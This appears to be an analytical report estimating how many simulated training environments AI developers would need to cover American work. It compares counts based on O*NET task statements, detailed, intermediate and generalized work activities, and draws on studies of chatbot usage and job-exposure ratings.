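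Mercor also has a commercial interest in the gap. It sells training data and evaluations. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), wrote that every job in the economy will need its own agents and announced $750 million in new funding at a $20 billion valuation. A map showing no coverage for 95% of statements is good advertising for such a company. The method is reasonable and Mercor describes its limits openly, but it had no incentive to look for a thirtieth benchmark that would have covered more of them.

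### Bundled and missing duties

Many task statements contain several duties. Managers' statements often begin with a phrase such as "plan, direct, or coordinate", and facilities managers "plan, administer, and control" budgets. Under the matching rule, planning a budget and controlling it are two environments. To plan a budget, a model might need a spreadsheet, last year's figures and requests from departments, and a judging model would have to decide whether the plan is sensible. To control the budget, the model would check actual spending in an accounting system, and a grader can compare the overspends the model finds with a known list.

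The lawyers' statement about legal documents is harder to divide. One simulation can cover both drafting and reviewing a lease, since both need the document, the client's instructions and a marking scheme. A patent application also needs technical drawings and a search of earlier inventions, so it probably needs a second environment. A will might fit into the first. Counting verbs or document types therefore doesn't give the number of environments. Counting the "atomic" activities in *Where can AI be used?* doesn't either, because the paper includes no check of which ones use the same tools.

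Suppliers' counts can exaggerate the problem. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark from another company that sells training data, lists 50 environments and 1,789 files for tax work alone. In one, a woman who has moved out of her condo asks whether to sell it in October or January. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would qualify for a tax break, but didn't mention the deadline after which she would lose it. The cases require a wide range of tax knowledge, but if they all use the same tools and grading method, they are 50 training tasks in one environment.

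Including work that isn't on O*NET's list would also raise the count. Researchers on TaskNet, a Stanford project, interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks with no counterpart in O*NET, or about 13 per occupation (Nordqvist, 2026, *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*). If all 923 occupations had as many missing tasks, the list would grow by about 12,000, to roughly 31,000.

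That projection is only an illustration, because it is based on just six occupations. Some of the 79 tasks may be details of work that O*NET describes in broader terms, and others may use software that a builder has already copied for a listed task. Conversely, TaskNet matched only 75% of the tasks that O*NET lists for those occupations, according to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* (2026). The other 25% may be out of date, or the people in the sample may not do them.

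### Repeated duties

Exact repetition seems to be uncommon in O*NET. *occ2vec* (2021), which turned descriptions of occupations into comparable numbers, found 16,804 different task texts across 873 occupations in an older release. That is about 19 per occupation, so there can't be many repeats. Some occupations do share wording, since the paper notes that a small number of tasks are core in some occupations and supplemental in others.

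Near repetition matters more. Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon (2026) measured it in *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth*, which examines whether wages grow more slowly when an occupation's duties become common in other occupations. They converted each statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated how similar it was to every other statement. Within O*NET, they linked two statements if their wording was identical after simplification, or if their similarity was more than seven standard deviations above the average for one of them.

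In the 2018 release, the average O*NET statement also appeared in 0.055% of other occupations. The study used 305 broad occupations, so this comes to about 0.17 other occupations per statement. To see what that means for a count, suppose that duplicates come in groups of *k* statements, each from a different occupation. Every statement in a group then has *k* − 1 counterparts, and merging the group removes *k* − 1 statements from the list. The share of the list that disappears is:

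share removed = 0.17 / *k*

Merging removes the most statements when all duplicates come in pairs. It would then remove about 8%, reducing the list from 18,838 statements to roughly 17,300. If duplicates came in groups of ten, merging would remove less than 2%. Either reduction is small compared with the 44% of statements that fail the physical test.

In the same study, simplifying the wording reduced the number of distinct statements by 26.7%. This much higher figure covers both O*NET and the old Dictionary of Occupational Titles, which supplied 85% of the statements, so it is not a duplication rate for O*NET.

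The true rate of duplication is probably higher than 8%, partly because seven standard deviations is a strict requirement. Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon also combined O*NET's 974 occupations into 305 groups before counting, so a duty that recurs only within one group does not count as shared. For example, if university teachers of anthropology and psychology were in the same group, duplicates found only between the two would be missed.

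Similar wording is also a poor guide to whether two duties can share an environment. Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon cite "Counts bananas" and "Counts or weighs and bundles items", which describe much the same work but have a low similarity score. The problem is greater for office work, where duties described in entirely different words can use the same spreadsheet.

Duties within one job can overlap in this way too. Demirer and colleagues describe a data scientist who defines a question, finds data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. The data scientist might ask AI for a draft report, let it find and analyse the data along the way, and check only the final text, which the researchers call a chain. O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so they used a language model to order each occupation's statements, and repeated the analysis with a list of business processes that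 practitioners had put in order. In both cases, the steps people give to AI occurred in consecutive runs far more often than expected by chance.

A model that will do three duties in a row needs to practice them together, because a mistake in finding the data will spoil the report. One larger environment covering all three statements would provide that practice, but three separate environments that each begin with perfect inputs would not. Similarly, after reviewing applications, a recruiter may contact applicants, arrange interviews and record the outcomes, all in the database that the builder has already made.

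## One environment per detailed work activity: about 2,100

Counting detailed work activities (DWAs) removes some of the repetition in O*NET's task statements. For example, human resources specialists and human resources assistants each have a task statement about reviewing job applications. Both statements belong to the DWA "Administer personnel recruitment or hiring activities", so a count of DWAs includes them once. One environment per DWA would mean 2,087 environments, about a ninth of the number of task statements.

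The Texas Workforce Commission made perhaps the best case for this unit, although its concern was hiring and training courses rather than AI. Around 2010 it wanted a common vocabulary that employers, colleges and job seekers could use to describe skills. It found occupations too broad for this, and task statements too numerous and changeable. Its *Detailed Work Activities Common Language Project* describes a DWA as work that people do in roughly the same way in several occupations. If that is right, a builder can simulate the activity once and write training tasks for every occupation that shares it.

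A DWA's verb and object also give the builder a starting point for designing the environment. It is fairly clear what a model would have to do for "Calculate shipping costs" or "Analyze website or related online data to track trends or usage".

### How the statements are distributed

O*NET's file for release 31.0 has 24,087 links between statements and DWAs, an average of 11.5 per DWA. This average is higher than the ratio of statements to DWAs, which is nine to one, because some statements link to several DWAs.

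The range around the average is wide. The table gives examples from Singulariki's *What work is made of*, which uses O*NET 30.3, and from the site's pages on the recruiting activities and on *Identify job or employment opportunities*.

| DWA | Occupations | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Record operational or production data | 87 | 111 |
| Order materials, supplies, or equipment | 70 | 75 |
| Evaluate student work | 55 | 115 |
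| Advise students on academic or career matters | 52 | 124 |
| Write grant proposals | 48 | 49 |
| Administer personnel recruitment or hiring activities | 7 | 15 |
| Identify job or employment opportunities | 1 | 1 |

"Record operational or production data" occurs in the most occupations, and "Advise students on academic or career matters" has the most task statements. At least nine of the 24 most widely shared detailed work activities are about teaching. Much of this repetition occurs because O*NET has a separate occupation for teachers of each university subject, so merging the repeated tasks is a clear improvement.

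Without the 24 DWAs that have the most statements, the average would still be about 10.8 statements per DWA, so a few very large DWAs do not explain it. Those 24 account for 1,670 links to statements, 7% of the total in release 30.3.

Other DWAs apply to only one occupation, such as "Identify job or employment opportunities". O*NET's documentation doesn't give their number, but anyone can count them using its file linking task statements to DWAs, which lists the occupation for each statement. A DWA linked to only one task statement doesn't combine any tasks and only restates that one in vaguer words.

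According to O*NET, the editors of an earlier list tried to remove statements that were unclear, duplicated or linked to only one occupation. This cut the list from about 4,400 statements to just over 2,300, which were linked to several occupations. The present list is about as long but evidently has looser criteria for inclusion.

Someone who built one environment for every DWA could also miss some duties entirely. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study of which work language models could speed up, noted that some task statements in O*NET release 27.2 had no DWA. One was a kindergarten teacher's duty to involve parent volunteers in children's activities.

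Many DWAs are physical, such as "Apply mortar" and "Braze metal parts or components". Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's test for physical work removed 43.9% of task statements. If the same share of DWAs failed, about 1,170 would remain. The estimate is rough because a single DWA can include both desk work and physical work, in which case the test has no right answer.

### Three activities under the matching rule

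"Write grant proposals" comes close to the ideal of one environment per activity. Many of the 48 occupations that share it are probably university teaching jobs in different subjects. The environment would need a word processor, a funder's call for proposals, a budget sheet and a file on the applicant's earlier work. A judging model would score the proposal against the funder's criteria. A chemist and a historian would start from different calls and files, but the tools and the kind of grader would be the same, so one environment is enough. The builder might still have to pay both a chemist and a historian to write marking schemes, which would raise the cost of the training tasks but not the number of environments.

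"Execute sales or other financial transactions" is a much worse fit. Eloundou and colleagues give two of its statements. Workers at a casino's cashier window "cash checks and process credit card advances for patrons", while online merchants "deliver e-mail confirmation of completed transactions and shipment". The casino worker needs a system for verifying checks and cards, and has to hand over cash. The merchant needs an order database and a mailbox. A program could check the final records in both cases, but the software and data have almost nothing in common, so these are two environments even if the cash is left out.

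The recruiting DWA falls in between. Singulariki lists all 15 of its statements, so it is possible to go through them by hand. They need at least five environments:

- an applicant database with a list of vacancies, which is enough for five statements about reviewing, selecting or referring applicants;
- a job board, for advertising vacancies;
- a simulated applicant, for interviews;
- a testing program with answer keys, for aptitude tests and written licence exams;
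- a personnel records system, for hiring paperwork.

Telling applicants whether they succeeded also requires a mailbox, which a builder could add to the applicant database or count as a sixth environment. Road tests and drug tests are partly physical, so software alone can't cover them. One environment is therefore too few for this DWA, but the 15 we get by counting task statements are far too many.

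Singulariki lists 19 statements from 18 occupations under a neighbouring DWA, *Recruit personnel*. Most are managers' duties, such as "Recruit, interview, and hire security personnel", and the same job board, applicant database and simulated applicant would cover the recruiting in them. Three other statements probably need something new. Coaches recruit athletes through letters, meetings and scholarships, which would require performance records and a simulated athlete who needs persuading. Research assistants recruit and schedule participants using a screening questionnaire and a calendar. University administrators help to select students using school records.

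The list also includes a construction manager's duty to obtain independent certification for green buildings. This has nothing to do with recruiting people and looks like a mistake in the links.

Leaving that one out, the two DWAs have 33 statements and need about eight environments, or four per DWA. If every DWA needed four, the total would be over 8,000. But two examples are a poor basis for an estimate, and the average would probably fall as we added related DWAs. For instance, Singulariki's *Hire personnel* includes another 29 statements from 27 occupations, and environments already on the list could probably cover most of that work.

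O*NET's *Related DWA* describes a search tool in which people choose activities from their current job and get a list of other occupations that include them. O*NET's links between activities suit that purpose. For example, its page for coaches and scouts lists "Recruit or hire project personnel" as related to recruiting athletes, which might help a coach who wants a new career. But a builder who treated the two activities as one environment would leave out most of what a coach does to attract an athlete.

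### Activities that overlap

The recruiting examples also show the opposite error, in which a count of DWAs puts similar work in two different units. The office supervisors' statement "Recruit, interview, and select employees" belongs to the DWA "Administer personnel recruitment or hiring activities", while the human resources managers' statement "Identify staff vacancies and recruit, interview, and select applicants" belongs to "Recruit personnel". The two statements describe nearly the same work and need the same three environments.

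A single statement can also count twice. According to Singulariki, O*NET links the farm labor contractors' statement "Recruit and hire agricultural workers" to both the "Administer" DWA and "Coordinate personnel recruitment activities". Both DWAs appear to refer to the same recruiting and hiring. Extra links are common, since release 31.0 has at least 5,249 more links than statements. They are often justified, because a statement that combines two duties should have two DWAs.

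Some DWAs barely differ, even in name. The list includes "Clean equipment or facilities" and "Clean facilities or equipment". For office work, it includes "Analyze financial records to improve budgeting or planning", "Analyze financial records to improve efficiency", "Analyze financial information" and "Analyze business or financial data". A set of accounts and a spreadsheet could support training tasks for all four, at least when the grader checks figures. Another 21 DWAs begin with "Advise others", on subjects from logistics to land management. Some need their own data, but probably not all 21.

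So 2,087 is too low where a DWA contains several kinds of work and too high where several DWAs contain the same kind. The two errors partly cancel, but they may not be the same size. Finding out would require repeating the recruiting exercise on a random sample of perhaps a hundred DWAs.

### How studies of AI and jobs have used this level

Researchers studying AI's effect on jobs faced a similar choice years before anyone was selling environments. *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations* (Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, 2018) scored 2,069 DWAs for their suitability for machine learning. Raters on a crowdsourcing website marked how strongly they agreed with each of 23 statements on a scale of one to five. Ten people scored each DWA, according to the slides *Using Big Data to Understand the Workforce*. One consideration was whether people could measure the inputs and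 results of the work well enough for a machine to learn the connection between them.

The researchers then carried the DWA scores down to task statements and up to occupations. The average was 3.47 at all three levels. The standard deviation was 0.32 among DWAs and 0.31 among statements. It was only 0.11 among occupations, because a typical job mixes suitable and unsuitable work. Since the statements took their scores from the DWAs, the close match between those two levels is no evidence that the choice of level is harmless. This method could not detect a difference between the casino cashier and the online merchant.

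*GPTs are GPTs* came closer to a real comparison because it used ratings at both levels. Eloundou and colleagues asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a piece of work takes without lowering its quality. The possible answers were no, yes with the model alone, and yes with additional software built on the model. People rated all 2,087 DWAs and some of the 19,265 task statements, and the researchers converted the DWA ratings into task-statement ratings. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, rated every task statement directly, with each statement paired with its occupation.

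The human and GPT-4 ratings were similar overall. The model alone could halve the time for 15% of statements according to the human ratings, and 14% according to GPT-4's. With additional software, the figures were 47% and 56%. Agreement on individual statements was more mixed. The table compares it with the agreement between two sets of GPT-4 ratings that used different wordings of the rubric. Each cell gives the percentage of statements with the same answer, then the correlation.

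| Can it halve the time? | People and GPT-4 | GPT-4 with two rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 80.8%; 0.22 | 91.1%; 0.61 |
| Model alone or with added software | 82.1%; 0.65 | 82.4%; 0.68 |

The 80.8% agreement between people and GPT-4 about what the model could do alone is only slightly better than chance. If two raters each said yes to about 15% of statements at random, they would still agree on roughly 75%, mostly by both saying no. On the broader question, chance agreement would be about 50%, and people and GPT-4 agreed almost as well as GPT-4 did with itself.

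The raters changed along with the level, so we can't conclude that DWAs work for broad questions and fail for narrow ones. People and GPT-4 may simply have rated ChatGPT's 2023 abilities differently. The human ratings are also a mixture, because Eloundou and colleagues collected extra ratings of individual statements where people's ratings and GPT-4's differed substantially. A fair test would have the same people rate the same work at both levels.

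The researchers did find one problem with using DWAs. Most of the human raters didn't know which occupations a DWA came from, and some of the resulting labels were plainly inconsistent. The researchers gave the casino and online merchant statements as an example and called grouping by activity alone "imprecise". A builder who had only the DWA's name to work from would face the same problem.

Later researchers have used different levels. Shao and colleagues used task statements for their survey of workers, and *Working with AI* used IWAs for chatbot conversations. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) rates individual task statements but also gives the rating model each statement's DWA, IWA and occupation. The model must divide the work into smaller steps and base its overall rating on the steps that take most of the worker's time. This method avoids treating everything under a DWA as the same,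 but it requires rating every statement.

In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) chose DWAs for building benchmarks from 4.5 million real chatbot conversations, because sorting the conversations by task statement gave less accurate matches and too few for each statement. Even at the DWA level, they found at least 50 suitable prompts for only 143 activities, or 6.9%. They estimated that a much broader search could reach 806 activities, at about 300 times the cost.

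Wan and colleagues covered the remaining activities by having a language model play workers and write prompts, which gave them benchmarks for all 2,087 DWAs. The benchmarks contain no simulated workplaces, so each prompt has to include all the information needed for an answer. A judging model then compares the answer with another model's. They estimate that the prompts cost less than $1,000 to produce, which doesn't include the separate expense of building environments where a model could do the work. They estimate that the prompts for GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark covering 44 occupations, cost more than $500,000, but they acknowledge that GDPval is better at testing work with tools.

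Their paper also shows how much the choice of level affects a claim about coverage. Anthropic's published data on the use of Claude included 17.2% of task statements but roughly half of all DWAs. The second figure is higher because Wan and colleagues counted a DWA as covered if at least one of its statements was, so one statement about advising students would be enough to cover the other 123. A supplier of environments who counted this way could report covering half of American work activities after simulating about a sixth of the tasks.

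### Whether other lists reach a similar number

The figure of 2,087 would look less like an accident of O*NET's history if several groups had independently catalogued work and each found a few thousand activities. The most recent candidate is *The UK Standard Skills Classification* (2026), which has 22 domains, 106 areas, 607 groups and 3,350 occupational skills, along with 22,583 tasks. The occupational skills are the closest equivalent to DWAs. There are 1.6 times as many of them as DWAs, and each covers an average of 6.7 tasks.

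The British team matched 97% of its skills to DWAs and 78% of its tasks to O*NET's task statements. High match rates are expected, because the team had used both O*NET lists as raw material, according to the government's *Summary of methodology* (2026). The other sources included British careers services and training standards, and the team checked the results against about eight million job advertisements. There is therefore some evidence independent of O*NET that the skills on the British list exist, but much less that there are about 3,000 of them.

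The British list's match with ESCO, the European Union's classification of skills and occupations, isn't independent support either. The team matched all 3,350 skills on the British list to ESCO, but it had also used ESCO skills to build the list. An Australian list of specialist tasks derives from the DWAs, and the government withdrew it in 2024. The Texas agency's list also began as a revision of O*NET's, though more than 6,000 workers and supervisors from almost 3,000 employers helped to check it. All of these projects found a list of this general kind useful, but they are too closely related to confirm its length independently.

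The length also depends on how readily the editors merge similar entries. The British team grouped phrases using the same kind of similarity score as Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon, then removed duplicates with language models and manual checks. Small differences in wording can affect the grouping. In one test, the phrase "Provide advice on trademarks" scored 0.67 with "Provide advice on trade controls", which is a different subject. It scored only 0.65 with a phrase about consulting clients on trademark issues, which was written with stray spaces and no capital letter. That score rose to 0.78 after the team tidied the second phrase.

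In places, the British list is closer to what a builder needs. O*NET has the DWA "Analyze chemical compounds or substances". The British group on chemical properties has seven skills, including separate ones for nuclear magnetic resonance, infrared spectroscopy and flow cytometry. These three use different instruments and produce different kinds of data, so they justify separate environments under the matching rule.

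## One environment per intermediate work activity: 332

An intermediate work activity (IWA) groups related DWAs, so counting IWAs should remove some of the overlap between DWAs. For example, "Recruit personnel" and "Administer personnel recruitment or hiring activities" need many of the same environments, and both belong to the IWA "Perform recruiting or hiring activities". One environment per IWA would mean 332 environments, each covering an average of about six DWAs and 57 task statements.

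The full list takes only a few minutes to read, and its entries vary a lot in breadth. One environment might be about right for each of "Schedule appointments", "Reconcile financial data" and "Design databases", but "Perform administrative or clerical activities" could describe a whole job. Some entries also overlap, such as "Develop business or marketing plans" and "Develop financial or business plans". One legal database could support both "Consult legal materials or public records" and "Research laws, precedents, or other legal data".

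Many IWAs are physical. The GWA for handling and moving objects alone includes 47 IWAs, such as "Embalm corpses" and "Hunt animals". If Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's test for physical work excluded IWAs at the same rate as task statements, about 186 would remain, though this estimate is even rougher than the one for DWAs.

### Recruiting people and reading documents

Two of the DWAs in the recruiting IWA need about eight environments between them. Singulariki lists at least six more DWAs, but the same environments would cover most of the hiring in them.

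A few duties need something new. "Audition or interview potential performers or staff members" needs recordings of performances and a judging model that can assess singing or acting. Under "Hire personnel", Singulariki lists a human resources managers' statement about "refereeing disputes, firing employees, and administering disciplinary procedures". These tasks aren't hiring, and they need simulated employees with grievances and a file of earlier warnings. The whole IWA therefore needs about ten environments.

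If every IWA needed ten environments, the total would be about 3,300, compared with more than 8,000 when extrapolating from the two recruiting DWAs. Both totals are very rough, but the difference suggests that counting by IWA removes a lot of repetition.

"Read documents or materials to inform work processes" is mixed in a different way. Singulariki's *Read documents or materials to inform work processes* lists 179 occupations that do it. Its most common DWAs involve reading work orders to find out what materials a product needs and studying blueprints to decide how to do a job. Singulariki's *Review technical documents to plan work* adds 21 statements from 13 occupations, and its *Read technical information needed to perform maintenance or repairs* adds 13 more statements.

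The matching rule would count at least three environments here rather than one, because work orders, blueprints and repair manuals are laid out in different ways. All three would be easy to build. A builder could put the documents in a folder, give the model a document viewer, and ask questions such as "What thickness of steel does this order specify?" A grader would compare each answer with the correct one.

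People read these documents to do other work. A machinist reads a work order to set up a machine, and a mechanic reads a manual to repair an engine. A model trained only on the questions would learn to find facts in documents, which is useful but a small part of either job. To train the rest, the builder would have to simulate the machine or the engine, and that simulation would need to include the work order or the manual anyway. So this IWA might need dozens of environments or none of its own, depending on whether the builder counts the reading separately from the work it supports.

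Recruiting duties share a purpose but need different tools, so a supplier could sensibly sell ten recruiting environments as a suite. A reading suite would be odd because the reading duties share an action but have different purposes.

### What Microsoft learned by sorting conversations into IWAs

*Working with AI*, Microsoft's study of Bing Copilot, is the most thorough use of this level so far. It used about 200,000 anonymized US conversations from January to September 2024. Half were sampled at random from all conversations, and half from those that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

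Other studies had matched conversations to task statements. Each statement belongs to one occupation, so this method makes it hard to see an ability that is useful in many jobs, such as editing text. The Microsoft researchers needed activities that occupations share because they wanted to estimate how relevant AI is to each occupation, including those whose members might never have used Copilot.

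GPT-4o summarized what the user wanted and what the chatbot did, in the style of an IWA. If a user asked for help with a faulty computer, the user's goal might be "Resolve computer problems" and the chatbot's action "Advise others on the design or use of technologies". A program then ranked all 332 IWAs by their similarity to the summaries, and GPT-4o classified them as matches or non-matches, 20 at a time. A typical conversation matched about three IWAs for the user's goal and six for the chatbot's actions.

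The researchers measured success for each IWA in three ways:

- **Feedback:** the share of rated conversations with a thumbs-up.
- **Completion:** the share of conversations in which a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, judged that the chatbot had completed the user's task.
- **Scope:** the share of conversations in which the chatbot showed that it could handle at least a moderate part of all the work in the IWA.

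Copilot did best at writing, explaining and communicating, and worst at creating images and analysing data. To get a score for an occupation, the researchers combined completion and scope:

score of occupation *i* = sum over IWAs *j* of (cⱼ × sⱼ × wᵢⱼ)

Here cⱼ is the completion rate of activity *j*, sⱼ is its scope share, and wᵢⱼ is its weight in the occupation. The sum includes only IWAs that account for at least 0.05% of Copilot use. The researchers calculated one score from users' goals and another from the chatbot's actions, and averaged the two.

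Only the weight wᵢⱼ depends on the occupation. An IWA has the same completion rate and scope share in every job that includes it, even if all the conversations behind those figures came from one kind of work. This may be why passenger attendants score slightly higher than technical writers (0.376 against 0.373). Copilot is good at giving people information, and the formula uses the same completion rate for attendants, even though they inform passengers in person.

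The scope measure gives some idea of how varied an IWA is. Across broad groups of occupations, average completion ranged from 0.80 to 0.94, but average scope was only 0.38 to 0.51. Copilot usually did what the user asked, but in about half of the conversations or more it showed that it could handle only a limited part of the activity. Success on one training task is likely to be similarly weak evidence of success on the rest of its IWA. The scope ratings are noisy, however. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, pairs of human raters scored from 0.12 to 0.66, and agreement between the model and people was even lower.

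People also found it hard to tell which IWA a conversation belonged to. When three of the researchers labelled a test set of 100 conversations by hand, their agreement averaged about 0.5 on a similar scale. The researchers blame unclear boundaries between IWAs, and say that many cases had no right answer. OpenAI had the same difficulty in a study of ChatGPT, where agreement between two annotators was only 0.27. According to *Where can AI be used?*, OpenAI's researchers also sorted conversations by IWA but reported the totals by GWA. If careful readers disagree this often, two suppliers with identical products could easily report different numbers of IWAs covered.

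The mixture of physical and desk work caused a further problem. "Provide general assistance to others" includes both answering customers' questions, which a chatbot can do, and carrying their bags, which it can't. To correct their IWA-based measure, the researchers had to go back to the task statements. They had GPT-5 label all 18,796 as physical or not, and reduced the weights of the chatbot's activities accordingly.

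### How many IWAs people use AI for

At the 0.05% threshold, Copilot conversations covered 127 of the 332 IWAs as user goals and 87 as chatbot actions. The researchers warn against reading much into such totals, because moving the threshold between 0.01% and 1% can change the estimated share of American workers with at least half of their work covered by AI use from nearly all to almost none.

In a later Microsoft study, *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same method on 105,000 conversations that office workers had with M365 Copilot Chat during one week in February 2026. This is the version of Copilot that companies use with their own files and email. They found 169 IWAs above the threshold, or 51% of the list. That figure appears to combine users' goals and the chatbot's actions, so it is not directly comparable with 127 or 87.

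The threshold is also low for activities this broad. On the user's side, an IWA needed the equivalent of only about 35 conversations to pass, all of which could be about one kind of work.

Counts and colleagues matched fewer IWAs to each conversation, averaging 1.7 for users' goals and 3.3 for the chatbot's actions. They used a smaller model and considered only the 20 most likely IWAs each time. Office workers may ask for simpler things, but the change of method is at least as likely to explain much of the drop.

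### Researchers who made their own groups

Anthropic's first Economic Index, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), studied how people use Claude. The researchers wanted to match a million conversations to individual task statements, but the full list was too long to fit in a prompt. They needed broader headings that Claude could search from the top down, and they had Claude write new ones instead of using O*NET's.

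A program converted each statement into 768 numbers representing its meaning, then divided the statements into groups of about 40 with similar meanings. Claude proposed broader headings for each group after also looking at statements just outside it. Claude then removed duplicate headings, assigned every statement to the best remaining one, and renamed each heading to fit the statements it now contained. The resulting hierarchy had 12 headings at the top, 474 in the middle and 19,530 task statements at the bottom.

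The variety of work did not determine the number 474. Handa and colleagues set a target for each level so that the ratio between successive levels would be constant:

ratio = (number at the top / number at the bottom)^(1/(L − 1))

L is the number of levels, in this case three. With 12 headings at the top and 19,530 tasks at the bottom, the formula gives about 484 headings for the middle level, and Claude came within ten of that. For four levels, it would give two middle levels, with about 141 and 1,660 headings.

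The formula also gives surprisingly good results for O*NET itself:

| Hierarchy | Target from the formula | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, middle level | 484 | 474 |
| O*NET, IWAs | 316 | 332 |
| O*NET, DWAs | 2,441 | 2,087 |

The O*NET targets depend only on there being 41 headings at the top, 18,838 statements at the bottom and two levels between them. Someone who knew nothing about the content of American jobs could therefore have estimated the number of IWAs to within 5%. There is no evidence that O*NET's staff used such a formula, and people who design a hierarchy may simply tend to space its levels evenly.

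The middle headings served mainly to organize the tasks. Anthropic reported its results by task statement and occupation, and its later Economic Index reports also matched usage to task statements, according to *Working with AI*.

In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) sorted much the same statements into 38 groups. They were modeling how automation changes wages and wanted each group to contain work that requires similar skills, so that someone good at one duty in a group would be equally good at the others.

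O*NET doesn't record the skills that each statement requires, so GPT-4o listed one to five for each. Another model converted these lists into numbers, and the HDBSCAN algorithm looked for dense clusters. HDBSCAN doesn't need the number of groups in advance, as many clustering methods do. It keeps the clusters that remain stable as the standard for closeness changes, and labels everything else as noise. Freund and Mann dropped the statements labeled as noise, which is reasonable in a wage model but not in a count of environments, because somebody still has to do the work those statements describe. An updated presentation, Freund and Mann (2026), keeps the 38 groups.

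Tasks that require similar skills can require different software. The group "Processing and Analyzing Records" includes checking financial statements and telling a treatment team how patients are reacting. A careful person might do both well, but an environment for the first task would need an accounting system, and an environment for the second would need a patient records system.

The researchers had also tried grouping statements by their wording, without the lists of skills. This tended to group work by setting. For example, it put treating patients over many years with reporting accidents to hospital staff. Such groups were no use for measuring skills. They might suit someone building environments better, since people in one workplace often share software, though a doctor and someone reporting an accident probably don't.

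### What would justify 332

From nearly the same statements, O*NET made 332 groups at this level, Anthropic's researchers made 474, and Freund and Mann made 38. Each number suits its purpose, but none was meant to estimate how many simulations a builder would need. The recruiting example suggests that 332 is too low if every environment has to satisfy the matching rule.

The number could still be useful if training carried over well within an IWA. If a model trained only to screen job applications became just as good at running auditions and hiring farm workers, for example, one environment would be enough for the recruiting IWA, even though simulating all of its duties would take ten. Freund and Mann's groups rest on a similar assumption about people. A lab could test the assumption for models by training one on a single DWA and measuring its improvement on the others in the same IWA.

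## One environment per generalized work activity: 41

One environment per generalized work activity (GWA), such as "Getting Information" or "Scheduling Work and Activities", would require 41 environments, each covering, on average, about eight IWAs and 460 task statements. A single supplier could plausibly build that many, so this is the most encouraging of the four counts for anyone who hopes to simulate a whole economy.

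### Scales for comparing any two jobs

O*NET's predecessor, the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, described jobs mainly by their tasks. Analysts wrote these tasks at different levels of detail, which made it hard to tell how similar two jobs were. According to the National Research Council's *The Content Model* (2010), O*NET's designers concentrated on characteristics that people could measure in every occupation and that would differ from one occupation to another.

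The GWAs are one set of these characteristics. *Development of Prototype Occupational Information Network (O\*NET) Content Model* (Peterson, Mumford and colleagues, 1995) defines a GWA as a group of similar behaviours that underlie the main functions of work.

Workers rate each GWA on importance, from 1 to 5, for comparing activities within a job, and on level, from 1 to 7, for comparing jobs. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Appendix G OE Work Activities Questionnaire Sept 2021* (2021) gives three examples on the level scale for each activity. For "Getting Information", following a standard blueprint is near the bottom, reviewing a budget is in the middle and studying international tax laws is near the top. Workers who consider an activity unimportant skip the level question.

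O*NET's *Work Activities* file for release 28.2 has 71,586 rows, which is 41 activities times two scales (importance and level) times 873 occupations. A roofer's job therefore has an entry for working with computers, and a programmer's has one for handling and moving objects. Jeanneret, in *Generalized Work Activities*, describes the benefit as a common frame of reference for widely different occupations. The two scales can rank activities differently. For endoscopy technicians, inspecting equipment is slightly more important than monitoring processes (4.60 against 4.50), but monitoring has the higher level (5.15 against 4.46).

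### Where the 41 came from

The idea goes back to the psychologist Ernest McCormick, who in 1959 distinguished job-oriented from worker-oriented descriptions of work. Job-oriented descriptions record tasks and technology, while worker-oriented ones record what the person does in more general terms, such as judging distances or using written information. McCormick and colleagues at Purdue University based the Position Analysis Questionnaire on the worker-oriented approach.

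In 1969, Jeanneret used factor analysis, which finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together, to identify 32 dimensions of work from questionnaires about 536 jobs. A 1987 analysis of more than 30,000 questionnaires found 31 dimensions, 22 of which largely matched those from a 1976 study. Peterson and colleagues drew on this research, similar questionnaires and studies of managers to write their list.

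The exact number still involved some judgement. The 1995 list had 42 GWAs, and Peterson and colleagues acknowledged that a few had little support in past research but seemed likely to matter more in future. The current questionnaire has no counterpart to one of the original headings, "Implementing ideas, programs, systems, or products", which drew on earlier categories as different as food preparation and installing electronic systems. In 1981, Outerbridge sorted 223 duties from 24 government occupations into 32 groups, and a later study of 113 occupations extended that list to 57. As with task statements, respondents' patience presumably limits how long the list can be, since the current form already takes an average of 25 minutes.

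Peterson and colleagues preferred worker-oriented research because its results did not depend on particular technology. A description such as "Processing Information" remains true when an office replaces paper files with a database. They also cite a 1988 study by Harvey and Hayes that analysed the same jobs with worker-oriented and task-based methods and found little agreement between the results. The task-based groups were specific to particular technologies, which is a drawback for comparing occupations, but someone building an environment needs to know the technology.

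### One behaviour, many tools

The questionnaire's own examples show how much a GWA leaves open:

| GWA | Lower-level example | Higher-level example |
|---|---|---|
| Processing Information | Calculate the cost of shipping packages | Compile data for a complex scientific report |
| Documenting/Recording Information | Record a patient's weight | Maintain information on the use of satellites for communications |
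| Working with Computers | Enter employee details into a database | Set up a computer system for a large multinational company |

Under the matching rule, each row needs at least two environments. A program can check a shipping cost against the right answer, but a scientific report needs different data and probably a model to grade it. The tools, the data and the grader change with the difficulty, even though the level scale treats the two tasks as easier and harder versions of one activity.

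The IWA "Perform recruiting or hiring activities" needs about ten environments. The GWA above it, "Staffing Organizational Units", needs more because it also includes promoting employees, which requires performance records. Extrapolating from the recruiting IWA gives a very rough total of 3,300 environments, or an average of about 80 for each of the 41 GWAs.

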